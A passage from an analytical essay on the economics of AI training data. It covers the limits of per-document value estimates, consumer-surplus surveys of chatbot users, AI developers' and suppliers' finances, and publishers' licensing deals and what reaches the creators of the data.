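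Scores for single documents are the least reliable because random variation between training runs affects them most. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the score on one of the ten tests rose from 52.2 to 57.5 when the blocked sites were left out, though those sites probably hadn't been doing that much harm. An article of 1,000 tokens is one hundred-millionth of their training text. Suppose that removing it would lower the average score by 0.003 points, a generous guess, and that the average varies by about 0.3 points from run to run. Reducing the typical error in the measured difference to the size of the effect would then take 20,000 training runs with the article and 20,000 without it.

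In practice, nobody can check a single article's score against its true effect on the model, and two runs could easily rank the same articles differently. A collecting society would be able to use such scores more reliably to divide money between large categories, such as medical journals and newspapers, than between individual articles.

### What a developer can use instead

The price of data also depends on how else a developer could get the same improvement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newer collections reduced the computing needed to reach the same test scores by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

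Most of the improvement came from collecting and filtering text better, so it isn't necessarily good news for the people who write the text. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that unpaid Reddit users had linked to and voted up. By 2025, developers could copy a far larger part of the web and use software to predict which pages would help. Patel and Han add that filtering may matter less for very large models, which can learn from almost everything.

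Algorithms that learn more from the same text do not necessarily weaken contributors' bargaining power. Patel and Han found that gains from better data and better recipes were mostly independent, so better recipes did not make good data less useful. Similarly, on the diminishing-returns curve from the bargaining section, losing half of the data reduces the value of a $100 million product by about $4 million. If a better algorithm doubles the product's value without changing the curve, the same loss reduces its value by about $8 million. Contributors lose bargaining power only if the algorithm flattens the curve or customers stop caring about further improvements.

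*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives figures for OpenAI's log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. They show how fast pretraining is improving, but not why. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. This means the typical probability given to the correct next token used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent.

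gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the simplest explanation is a backlog, with two years of ordinary research and delayed increases in scale arriving at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks the leap is real but notes that the test set is small and that a change in how the models split text into tokens may distort the comparison. For data contributors, a more basic problem is that the test text is OpenAI's own code. It cannot show whether journalism or fiction has become easier to predict, or how much of the gain came from new data.

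**Tasks a machine can check.** Software can check whether a program passes its tests and whether many mathematical answers are correct, so a developer can use reinforcement learning to train a model on such tasks without human-written solutions to copy. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly equal but whose capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss figures leave out this stage of training.

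Text still matters because, as Raschka explains, pretraining supplies the knowledge that later training teaches the model to use. But reinforcement learning makes the product more valuable without necessarily increasing what the developer would lose if an archive were missing, so the archive's owner could end up with a smaller share of a larger total. The Norwegian study supports this, since nearly 5,000 instructions and example answers written by research assistants narrowed the gap between the models with and without publishers' work. Money would tend to move towards people who can write good tasks and experts who can judge answers that no program can check, such as legal advice.

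Developers also train on synthetic data, which is text that earlier models wrote. Patel and Han did not test how well this works, but they warn that pretraining progress would stall if the benefits turned out to be limited, because people are not producing another internet's worth of text. Kandpal and colleagues left synthetic text out of the Common Pile because it is unsettled whether an open licence can cover the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. That uncertainty matters to owners who hope to rely on renewable licences, because a model that has learned from an archive could write training material for its successor, and the developer might keep much of the archive's benefit after the licence ends. However, synthetic text cannot report an event that no source has recorded.

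With the seven-year half-life mentioned earlier, training text loses about 9 per cent of its value each year, which suggests that models need recent reporting. But when Fan and colleagues removed all the news publishers on their list from the training data, the model did no worse on questions about politics or about facts that had changed over time.

This is probably because the experiment removed one group of sites from a collection gathered at a single moment, when other pages had already repeated the reporters' findings. If the reporters stopped working, those pages would have nothing new to repeat, so the experiment is weak evidence about the value of a continuing supply of journalism. A reporter's bargaining power is greatest in the hours before others copy the story, when a chatbot has to fetch the original article to answer a question about it.

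On this evidence, English-language general news archives and most writers on widely covered subjects are in a weak bargaining position. Medical publishers, publishers in small languages and sources of fresh facts are harder to replace. But even a clear gain on a test does not necessarily bring in money. A 1.6-point rise on biomedical questions could win a developer a hospital contract, or customers might not notice it.

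Developers are best placed to know how much particular data adds, because they see both their own experiments and their sales, but they seldom publish either. Pachocki writes that releasing even the loss figures took some consideration, because the figures help competitors. Publishers who want to know what their work adds must usually rely on academic experiments with much smaller models.

Norway's rights holders were an exception, since they saw the results for their own material. Some then demanded a new interpretation of the agreements under which the project had used their newspapers. The team had to remove about 1 billion words from the base collection before it could release a model, and the model performed about as well without them.

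## How much goes to users, developers and their suppliers

Users seem to have received most of the benefit from AI models so far, and investors have covered much of the cost. Companies report what they earn and spend, but nobody records what a chatbot is worth to someone who uses it for free, so economists ask people how much they would have to be paid to give it up.

### Putting a price on a free chatbot

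Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, proposed a way to value digital goods. Researchers offer each participant one sum of money, say $20, to give up a service for a month. The sum varies between participants, and the share who refuse at each level gives a demand curve. The original experiments had real stakes, so a careless answer could leave a participant worse off (Brynjolfsson, 2025).

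The surveys about AI ask people whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, for a month in exchange for a certain sum, but nobody pays them or cuts off their access. As Nguyen points out in *What is generative AI worth?*, a subscriber who gives up the service also stops paying for it, so the sum people demand measures consumer surplus, not total value.

The best-known estimate of users' gains, which Peukert relied on, is $97 billion for 2024. It appeared in a *Wall Street Journal* article by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google took in roughly $7 billion from AI tools in the United States in 2024. In his slides, Collis calculates the $97 billion as 82.3 million users × $98 a month × 12 months, and puts users' share of the gains at about 93 per cent.

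The $98 is the area under the demand curve. Joining the points in Collis's slides with straight lines reproduces it:

| Offer for a month without AI | Users who would refuse | Added to average value since the previous offer |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 55.9% | $0.78 |
| $3 | 50.6% | $1.07 |
| $7 | 46.5% | $1.94 |
| $20 | 42.1% | $5.76 |
| $55 | 28.4% | $12.34 |
| $150 | 27.5% | $26.55 |
| $400 | 12.2% | $49.63 |

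Between $20 and $55, for example, about 35 per cent of users would refuse on average, so that $35 step adds $12.34 to the total. Half of the total comes from the last step, so it depends on the people who saw the two highest offers. The share who refuse hardly changes between $55 and $150, perhaps because some people turned down the money without thinking about the amount. Ignoring all value above $55 would cut the average from $98 to $22 and users' share from 93 per cent to about three quarters.

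The same points give a median of $3.39. Both figures match those in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), from a survey of 1,491 people in July 2025. The $97 billion therefore seems to combine a value from mid-2025 with the number of users in 2024. It is probably too high for 2024, because a smaller survey in December 2024 found a median of only 52 cents.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the survey in March 2026 with 1,908 users and offers of up to $500. They fitted a smooth curve to the answers, in which the share who refuse an offer p is

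1 / (1 + (p/m)^β)

Here m is the median value and β sets how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. The average value was $124.50 a month and the median was $11.48. For 115 million users, the average works out to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen's updated estimate for July 2026 is $183 billion. From March to July the number of users grew, but the value per user fell slightly.

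Part of the rise may come from a change in the survey. The offers in Collis's slides stop at $400, whereas those in March 2026 went up to $500. Twelve per cent of users refused even $500, so counting their value between $400 and $500 adds at least $12 to the average. If the July 2025 figure comes from the answers in the slides, the value per user grew by at most 15 per cent like for like, rather than the reported 27 per cent.

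### Gains and losses outside the surveys

Brynjolfsson and colleagues list reasons why their total may be too low. People may forget the AI inside search engines and customer-service systems, and giving up AI for a year might hurt more than twelve times as much as giving it up for a month. For 12 per cent of users, the calculation stops at the highest offer they refused, and it counts only Americans aged 18 to 64. The total could also be too high, because people who risk nothing by refusing an offer may exaggerate how much they value AI.

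The surveys of chatbot users also miss most of what businesses gain. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments that added AI to seven customer services on a large online retail platform. Sales rose by between 0 and 16.3 per cent, with the same inputs and prices. But some of those sales may have come from rival shops, so the gain to the economy as a whole was probably smaller than the platform's.

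The $172 billion also leaves out losses to displaced workers, such as an illustrator whose customers now generate their own pictures. Nearly half of the March respondents used AI for work. If a freelance designer wins a commission because AI makes her faster, she will value the tool highly, but the designer who lost the commission may not be in the sample. The surveys therefore measure users' gains, which may differ considerably from society's.

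### What developers earn and spend

Developers have so far earned much less than their users appear to gain. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts showing 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion. The reported net loss was larger, at $38.5 billion, mainly because of accounting changes in the value of investors' claims on the company.

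Providing the service cost OpenAI $7.5 billion, which left it 43 cents of each dollar of revenue before other expenses. It also spent $19.2 billion on research and development and $5.7 billion on sales and marketing. Whether OpenAI has money to pay data contributors therefore depends on whether research on the next model counts as a cost of the current product or as an investment.

Sales have grown quickly since then. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Anthropic filed its prospectus for a stock-market listing in October 2026 and added third-quarter results in November. Its revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, while an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million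 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of roughly $2.5 billion in the third quarter, a margin of 15 per cent. That measure leaves out share-based pay and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Share-based pay is a real cost to existing shareholders, so the adjusted margin somewhat overstates the company's profitability. Dina notes that Anthropic counts all sales through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, so the two companies' revenues are not strictly comparable.

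### What the suppliers receive

OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, more than it received from all its customers. Zitron believes the largest part, $10.6 billion recorded under research and development, mostly paid for training models. Investors' money therefore went through OpenAI to its main cloud supplier.

Computing also accounts for most of Anthropic's costs. By Sacra's calculations, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. Anthropic blames the increase on $5 billion of short-term contracts, which cost far more than its long-term ones.

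Anthropic's future commitments are much larger. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts them at about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027. SiliconANGLE reports that the company has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029 and to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

Chipmakers have the clearest profits in the chain. In the year to January 2026, Nvidia earned an operating profit of $130.4 billion on revenue of $215.9 billion (Fortune, 2026). About $194 billion of that revenue came from data centres, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported an operating profit of $77.5 billion, nearly three times the combined quarterly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia has many other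 customers, and its chips will work for years, so much of this profit depends on buyers' expectations of future income from AI rather than on what AI earns now.

Cloud companies' share is harder to estimate. OpenAI's accounts show how much it paid Microsoft, but working out Microsoft's profit would require knowing how much Microsoft spent on chips, buildings and electricity to provide the service.

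Suppliers of computing can insist on payment because a lab that stops paying loses the service, and because computing capacity, unlike data, can't be used by one customer and still be available to others. A publisher can't make a comparable threat once a lab has copied its articles.

### What a valuation means

Anthropic's shares went on sale in November 2026 at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). Earlier in the year, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*).

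These sums are not part of any one year's surplus. A share is a claim on future profits, so adding its price to those profits would count the same money twice. If investors want a return of 8 per cent a year and expect constant profits forever, a company worth $1.5 trillion has to earn $120 billion a year. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to about $10 billion a year.

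Investors may expect the total surplus to grow, computing to become cheaper or businesses to buy much more, so the gap does not necessarily mean that they expect Anthropic to take a larger share. American consumers alone could hardly supply the money, since $120 billion is about two thirds of what Nguyen estimates they gain from all AI tools.

### A rough split for 2025

The table combines a survey with OpenAI's full accounts for 2025, the most recent year for which both are available. Figures are in billions of dollars.

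| Party | Gain or loss | What the figure covers | Measured or guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | +116 | All AI tools, US adults aged 18 to 64 | Estimated from hypothetical offers |
| Developers | +5.6 | OpenAI's revenue minus the direct cost of its service | Measured, from audited accounts |
| Investors | −26.5 | OpenAI's research, marketing and administration; excludes changes in share value | Measured, from audited accounts |
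| Suppliers | about +9 | Profit on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Guessed from a measured payment of $17.2 billion |
| Contributors | 0 to +3 | Payments for data, minus the cost of doing the work | Guessed |

The developer and investor rows add up to OpenAI's operating loss of $20.9 billion. The suppliers' figure assumes that half of Microsoft's charges went on chips, that Nvidia made its usual 60 per cent profit on those, and that Microsoft made 20 per cent on the whole. The accounts suggest a ceiling of $8.6 billion for contributors, which is the part of its research budget that OpenAI spent outside Microsoft. That money had to cover salaries as well as most payments for data. Income that contributors lose to AI could make their true figure negative.

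The rows cover different sets of companies and users, so they cannot be turned into exact percentages. OpenAI's costs were for users worldwide, and its competitors also lost money, including Anthropic, which made an operating loss in every quarter of 2025. The rows leave out gains to businesses and to users abroad, both of which could be large.

Users probably gain the most, but by how much is less certain. Counting value only up to $55 a month would reduce their immediate gain from $116 billion to $26 billion, about what investors spent on AI in 2025. On that estimate, any larger return to users from that spending has to come later.

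### How competition passes gains to users

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators kept only about 3 per cent of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. Competition is one reason. In the earlier example, a product is worth 10 to a user, costs 3 to provide and sells for 4. If the user could instead run a weaker model worth 7 at a cost of 1, they would gain 6, so the developer of the better product could not charge more than 4 without losing the customer.

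Downloadable models, such as Meta's Llama, provide this kind of alternative. The developer publishes the weights, and any company with suitable computers can run the model. These hosting companies compete until the price is close to the cost of computing. Published weights can limit prices for longer than a rival lab can, because the lab may later raise its own price or merge with the leader, while nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

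In this example, users stop gaining when only the better product improves. If it becomes worth 14 while the downloadable model stays at 7, the developer can raise the price from 4 to 8 and keep the whole improvement, leaving users with 6 as before. Users' gains therefore depend on the second-best option, and they benefit from the leader's advances only when others catch up. With no alternative at all, the developer could charge nearly 14.

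Some evidence suggests that competition is currently strong. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan, and Dina reports that aggressive price cuts helped OpenAI's sales recover. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in the value of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to their users, which suggests that many people could switch without losing much.

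Much of the benefit goes to businesses first. Sacra reports that about 11,900 large customers provided 74 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. Whether households also gain depends on competition in those customers' industries. If competing insurers all use AI to cut the cost of processing claims, premiums should fall, but an insurer with no rivals could keep the savings.

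Competition between developers can also benefit suppliers instead of users. If labs bid against each other for scarce computing power and the cost of the example product rises from 3 to 4, the supplier gains 1, the developer's profit disappears, and the user is no better or worse off. Nvidia's gross margin of nearly 75 per cent and Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts fit this pattern. More chip makers or spare data-centre capacity would shift some of that money to developers and, through price competition, to users.

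Users could end up with a smaller share if only a few companies can afford to keep developing models. Commitments of hundreds of billions of dollars are hard for a newcomer to match, and a supplier can also be a competitor. SpaceX, for example, rents computers to Anthropic and develops its own language models. Developers of downloadable models might stop publishing their best work once it becomes valuable enough to sell. Customers who have built their systems around one model, or whose assistant has learned their habits, would find it hard to switch even if alternatives existed.

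The surveys suggest that a dominant developer could gain a lot by charging people different prices. Half of users would give up AI for a month for about $11, while 12 per cent would refuse $500. A single high price would drive away the first group, and a single low price would capture little of what AI is worth to the second. The company would therefore try to separate them, for example by reserving its best models for expensive subscriptions.

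Users could lose even without a monopoly, because investors will not cover losses for ever. OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar it earned in 2025. Free users may face stricter limits or more of the advertising that OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in February 2026. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that by August the company expected advertising to bring in $1 billion a year, about 2 per cent of the annual revenue rate it reached in September.

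Higher developer profits would not necessarily hurt data contributors, because in Peukert's model developers with market power bear more of a royalty themselves. But a lab without close rivals would also lose fewer customers if it did not use contributors' work.

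## What data contributors have been paid

OpenAI's audited accounts record what it paid Microsoft in 2025, but nobody has published a similar figure for payments for data. The evidence comes from press releases, company filings and newspaper reports, which a few people have gathered into lists. Most of the deals on those lists have no known price, and the compilers disagree about what counts as a deal.

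### What the lists contain

Jia and colleagues collected 73 data deals from 2016 to 2025. Of these, 26 were for news, 16 for images, 15 for academic material and 14 for posts by ordinary users. OpenAI was the buyer in 24. Only 16 of the deals have a price, and Jia and colleagues put their total at $677.3 million.

That total mixes annual and multi-year sums. It includes all five years of News Corp's $250 million contract with OpenAI, but only one year of Reddit's contract with Google, at $60 million. Counting a single year of the News Corp contract would reduce the total to $477 million. For four contracts with the image library Shutterstock, each reported at $25–50 million, Jia and colleagues use the lower figure, and the higher one would add $100 million. Four of the 73 entries are court disputes, such as the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI.

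Six entries mention sharing revenue with the people who supplied the data, but only one has a published amount, $2,500 per book. Jia and colleagues conclude that creators' royalties round to zero, which is accurate for the disclosed money, but nobody outside the companies knows what the other five deals paid. Shared revenue also doesn't necessarily reach individuals. Perplexity shares revenue with news publishers, whose reporters may get none of it.

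Rob Kelly, who once ran the licensing business of a magazine company, keeps a longer list in his newsletter, Media & the Machine. Its *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) had counted 91 public deals by June, including 48 for news, 16 for music or other audio and 12 for images or video. By September the list had 99, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). OpenAI was the buyer in 53 per cent of the first 34 deals he listed, but in 26 per cent of the 91. Sellers therefore have more customers than before, which helps them mainly because they can sell the same archive again.

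Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list 24 transactions from 2020 to 2025. Their list is useful for showing how buyers and sellers arrive at a price, but less useful for totals because it includes a legal settlement, a satellite company's annual revenue and Salesforce's purchase of the software firm Informatica for about $8 billion.

### How contracts set a price

Some buyers pay by the unit. HarperCollins licensed books to Microsoft for $5,000 each, independent musicians have sold tracks for €0.30 to €2, and video makers have sold unpublished footage for $1 to $4 a minute. The stock library Freepik licensed about 200 million images for roughly $6 million, or about 3 cents each. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas observe that this method works when the units are easy to count, similar in value and available through an intermediary that can negotiate for all the owners.

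Large publishers and platforms usually sell access to a whole collection for a fixed period and a fixed fee. Other buyers pay for work instead of content, by commissioning new data or hiring a firm to label existing data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also count free public datasets and the implicit exchange of users' data for a free service.

The next table gives the main contracts, with most of the prices taken from a survey by Quartz.

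| Seller | Buyer | Reported price | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | Over $250m for five years | Current and archived articles |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50m a year for three years | Articles for AI products |
| Reddit | Google | About $60m a year | A continuing feed of posts |
| *New York Times* | Amazon | $20–25m a year | Articles for summaries and training |
| People Inc. | OpenAI | At least $16m a year | Magazine articles and archives |
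| Axel Springer | OpenAI | About $13m a year for three years | News articles |
| *Financial Times* | OpenAI | $5–10m a year | News articles |
| Wiley | Undisclosed | $23m, then $21m | Academic and scientific books |
| Informa | Microsoft and others | Over $75m expected in 2024 | Academic publications |
| Shutterstock | Several | $138m expected in 2024 | Images and video |
| Associated Press | Anthropic | Undisclosed | Election-night polling data |
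| Condé Nast | Meta | Undisclosed | Terms undisclosed; several years |

Even the reported prices are uncertain. Quartz put Axel Springer's contract at $13 million a year and Nieman Lab put it at about $10 million a year, while Jia and colleagues list a total of more than $20 million. They also say Reddit had "banked" $203 million by early 2024, but Quartz explains that this was the combined value of contracts lasting two to three years, so Reddit had yet to receive most of the money.

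OpenAI paid News Corp partly in credits for its services. A dollar of credit costs OpenAI less than a dollar of cash, because OpenAI spent 57 cents of each dollar of revenue on providing its service in 2025. The credit may also be worth less than cash to News Corp, which might not have bought that much AI otherwise. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add that a publisher that builds its systems around the credits will find it harder to leave OpenAI. They also describe the contract as exclusive, but News Corp later made a deal with Meta, so any exclusivity was limited.

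Licensing income is a small share of publishers' revenue but a much larger share of their profit. Nieman Lab calculated that OpenAI's payment to People Inc., then called Dotdash Meredith, was about 1 per cent of the company's 2024 revenue. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that News Corp had revenue of $2.28 billion and net income of $215 million in its latest quarter. At full value, its OpenAI and Meta contracts bring in $25 million a quarter. That is about 1 per cent of revenue but perhaps a tenth of profit, since selling an existing article again costs almost nothing.

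The two contracts reported in November 2026 show how little the public learns about many deals. Condé Nast, which publishes *Vogue* and *The New Yorker*, had not announced its deal with Meta. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that the publisher's departing chief executive mentioned the deal at an internal meeting attended by about 5,000 people. News of the Associated Press's contract with Anthropic also came from unnamed sources, who spoke to the trade magazine Adweek.

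### From training to answers

The Associated Press's three known AI contracts reflect a wider shift in what developers buy, from archives, which are most useful for training, to current data that models can use to answer questions. In 2023 the agency licensed its archive to OpenAI. In January 2025 Google announced that the agency would supply a live feed for Gemini. The November 2026 contract with Anthropic covered polling data that let Claude answer questions on the night of the US midterm elections. Ehsan notes that the report of the deal does not mention race calls, results or the archive.

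Kelly counted two deals for attribution or live access in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025. He told The Media Copilot that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and that training is now the emphasis in 40 to 50 per cent. These two shares are not quite comparable, because a contract can include training without emphasising it, so the decline in training deals may be smaller than it looks. Kelly doubts that developers have run out of material to train on.

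One reason for the change is that publishers can withhold future articles but not the archive a developer has already copied. Another is legal uncertainty. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, argues that nobody wants to build a system of payment for training when a court might soon rule that developers don't have to pay for it. The next section covers the court cases.

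AI companies can still pay a flat fee for content used in answers. A People Inc. executive described its contract with Meta as an "all-you-can-eat" deal. The company also sells through Microsoft's pay-per-use marketplace, according to Digiday's *People Inc.'s Jon Roberts on the AI licensing boom*. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* that Amazon agreed to pay by usage for articles from Reach, the publisher of the *Mirror* and *Express*.

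Flat fees and payment by usage divide risk differently between developers and contributors. At 1 cent per use, OpenAI's minimum payment to People Inc. would cover 1.6 billion uses a year, so People would earn more from a usage contract only if ChatGPT drew on its articles more often than that. Usage pricing also gives the developer a reason to use a source less or find a cheaper one, which a flat fee does not. According to Quartz, Reddit has been discussing a contract with Google and OpenAI that would pay it more as its posts became more valuable to AI answers.

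Usage pricing requires an agreed unit. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of websites, let owners charge for each visit by an AI crawler from July 2025. A year later it decided that visits were a poor measure. PPC Land's *Cloudflare stops charging AI per crawl and starts paying per answer* (2026) explains that an AI system might use a page in thousands of answers after one visit, or never use it after many. More than half of the visits by bots that Cloudflare considers legitimate are to pages that have not changed since the last visit.

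Cloudflare is therefore trying two other methods with partners. The search company Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their content appears in its results, and You.com lets AI agents buy individual pieces of content as needed. Neither has published a price. Websites can count their own visits, but only the AI company can see what went into an answer, so publishers paid by use have to trust its reports.

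Some sellers want customers more than fees. Yelp's contract with OpenAI, for example, puts a button in ChatGPT's answers that lets someone looking for a plumber request a quote through Yelp. Google's December 2025 deals with publishers don't mention licensing and describe the payments as an extension of existing partnerships, according to Tobitt. Google may prefer this wording because it can then pay some publishers without accepting that it needs their permission.

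### Whether a deal brings readers

Many contracts for answer-time use also promise credit and links, which could bring publishers readers as well as money. TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging AI crawlers, measures how often people click through from an AI answer to the source. Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren't slowing web scraping* reports TollBit's finding that the click-through rate on sites with licensing deals fell from 8.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.33 per cent in the fourth. On sites without deals, it fell from 0.8 per cent in the second quarter to 0.27 per cent in the fourth, according to TollBit (2026).

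The Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, used these figures in a report on the licensing market. Courtney Radsch, who co-wrote the report, wrote for Brookings that the advantage of having a deal had "essentially evaporated" by late 2025. The figures support a weaker claim. Licensed sites had about 11 times the click-through rate of other sites at the start of the year and still had about five times the rate at the end. However, the difference in clicks did become very small, falling from about 80 per 1,000 opportunities to click to about 11.

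It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from the deals. AI companies mostly sign well-known publishers, and people may be more likely to click on a familiar publisher whether or not it has a deal. A better test would compare each publisher before and after it signed.

Publishers may lose more money from falling readership than they earn from licensing. Radsch cites industry estimates that falling referrals cost publishers about $2 billion a year in advertising. Signing a contract does not necessarily prevent this loss, since AI answers keep readers away from a publisher's site whether or not the developer pays.

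### What intermediaries keep

Most publishers cannot negotiate with an AI company. *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (Price, 2026) reports that OpenAI has contracts with about 35 publishers, Perplexity's programme includes about 20 outlets and Microsoft's marketplace opened with eight. Local newspapers, regional broadcasters and publications in languages other than English are largely absent from these deals. Peukert points out that negotiating and checking a contract has fixed costs, which only the largest owners and developers can easily afford.

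More than a dozen companies now offer to do this work for smaller publishers. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026), Radsch says TollBit charges publishers nothing while ProRata takes 50 per cent. She compares a 30 per cent cut with the fees of Apple's and Google's app stores, which critics attribute to monopoly.

These percentages are not directly comparable. ProRata runs its own AI search engine and promises publishers half of its revenue, so the half it keeps has to cover the work of a developer as well as an intermediary. Half would be a far larger share of revenue than any chatbot company is known to pay. But as far as Kelly knew in September 2026, ProRata's publishers had not yet received any money, since a share of revenue is worth little until the product has sales.

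Publishers may be no better off if an intermediary charges the AI company instead of them. Suppose an AI company will pay at most 1 cent in total for a page. If the intermediary charges the AI company 0.3 cents, the publisher can get at most 0.7 cents, the same as if the intermediary had taken 30 per cent of a 1 cent payment to the publisher.

Other intermediaries sell publishers' content without the publishers' agreement. Firms such as Exa, Tavily and Firecrawl collect web pages and sell the results to AI companies, advertising agencies and investment firms. Digiday reports that the media consultant Matthew Scott Goldstein identified 21 such vendors. Pachal cites an estimate that the business is worth about $1 billion a year, and says very little of this reaches newsrooms. Part of the money presumably pays for technical work, such as cleaning and searching the pages.

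Scraping services limit what publishers can charge because buyers can get pages from them instead. According to TollBit, advanced scraping services charge up to $22.50 for 1,000 pages. At the top price, OpenAI's minimum payment to People Inc. would buy about 700 million pages a year. If OpenAI needs fewer than that, it is also paying for something a scraper can't sell, such as permission, reliable access or protection from a lawsuit.

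### What reaches the people who made the data

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list 24 transactions, and count seven that pay the original creators and 17 that reward only intermediaries. However, their table marks only nine deals as paying creators nothing, including those of News Corp, Reddit and Wiley. Several others are partial, unclear or not applicable, and one of the seven that pay creators is a legal settlement. The evidence supports the claim that most large licences give creators no stated share, but the number that do so is uncertain.

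Book authors have done better than most. HarperCollins gives authors half of the $5,000 it receives for each title. Paying them is straightforward because a book has an identifiable author and a contract that governs new uses. Academic authors have had less say. Jia and colleagues cite reports that Taylor & Francis, Informa's academic publisher, made its deal with Microsoft without its authors' knowledge, whereas Cambridge University Press wrote to 20,000 authors asking them to opt in.

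Reporters generally receive nothing beyond their salaries. An exception is *Le Monde*, which passes 25 per cent of its AI revenue to its journalists. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute this to the journalists' union, which could negotiate for all of them. A newspaper could argue that it already pays for the reporting and that the licence helps to cover salaries. That argument is reasonable for staff but weaker for freelancers, whose pay stops when the newspaper stops commissioning them.

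Reddit's users receive nothing from its licences. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has also signed deals with five technology companies, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*. Wikipedia's editors are unpaid too, but the foundation is a charity that maintains the site for them and its readers, while Reddit's income belongs to its shareholders.

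Even if Freepik passed on a generous half of its 3 cents an image, a photographer with 1,000 pictures in the collection would get only $15. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas classify Freepik's deal as paying creators nothing and Shutterstock's as paying them partially, through a royalty fund.

Individuals who pool their data receive similar amounts. Vana, a company that lets people contribute personal data to shared collections, has more than a million users, and typical payouts are a few dollars, according to Quartz. Its chief executive, Anna Kazlauskas, co-wrote *The Economics of AI Training Data* and has a commercial interest in the case for paying contributors. The small payouts fit the earlier bargaining models, in which one more person's data adds very little to a large collection.

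### People hired to make data

People who make data to order do not face the problem that a developer already has a copy of their work. Mercor, which finds specialists for AI labs, had annualized revenue of $450 million in September 2025. It does not publish how much of this it pays to the experts, but the total is about as much as all the publishers, platforms and image libraries in the table above receive in a year. Developers seem willing to spend heavily on human work that they cannot copy from the web.

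An expert's pay depends mainly on what else the expert could earn. A lab that wants a tax lawyer to write and grade difficult questions has to offer enough to draw the lawyer away from tax work, but it has no reason to offer a share of the earnings from the improved model. For the same reason, workers in poorer countries earn much less, even when a product depends on their work. Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* in January 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay the outsourcing company Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text, while the Kenyan workers who did the labelling took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama replied that the hourly rate also had to cover buildings, benefits and managers.

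Workers on hourly contracts normally have no claim on what a model earns after their work ends. If a radiologist's corrections make a model good enough to sell to hospitals, the developer keeps the gain, and the radiologist may face more competition. Kazlauskas told Quartz that people who teach an AI system to do their job should own the resulting model. Workers would then bear some of the risk that the model fails, and many would probably refuse lower pay now in exchange for an uncertain return later. A royalty on top of a modest hourly rate would divide the risk, but it would require measuring how much each worker contributed to the model's returns, which researchers cannot yet do reliably.

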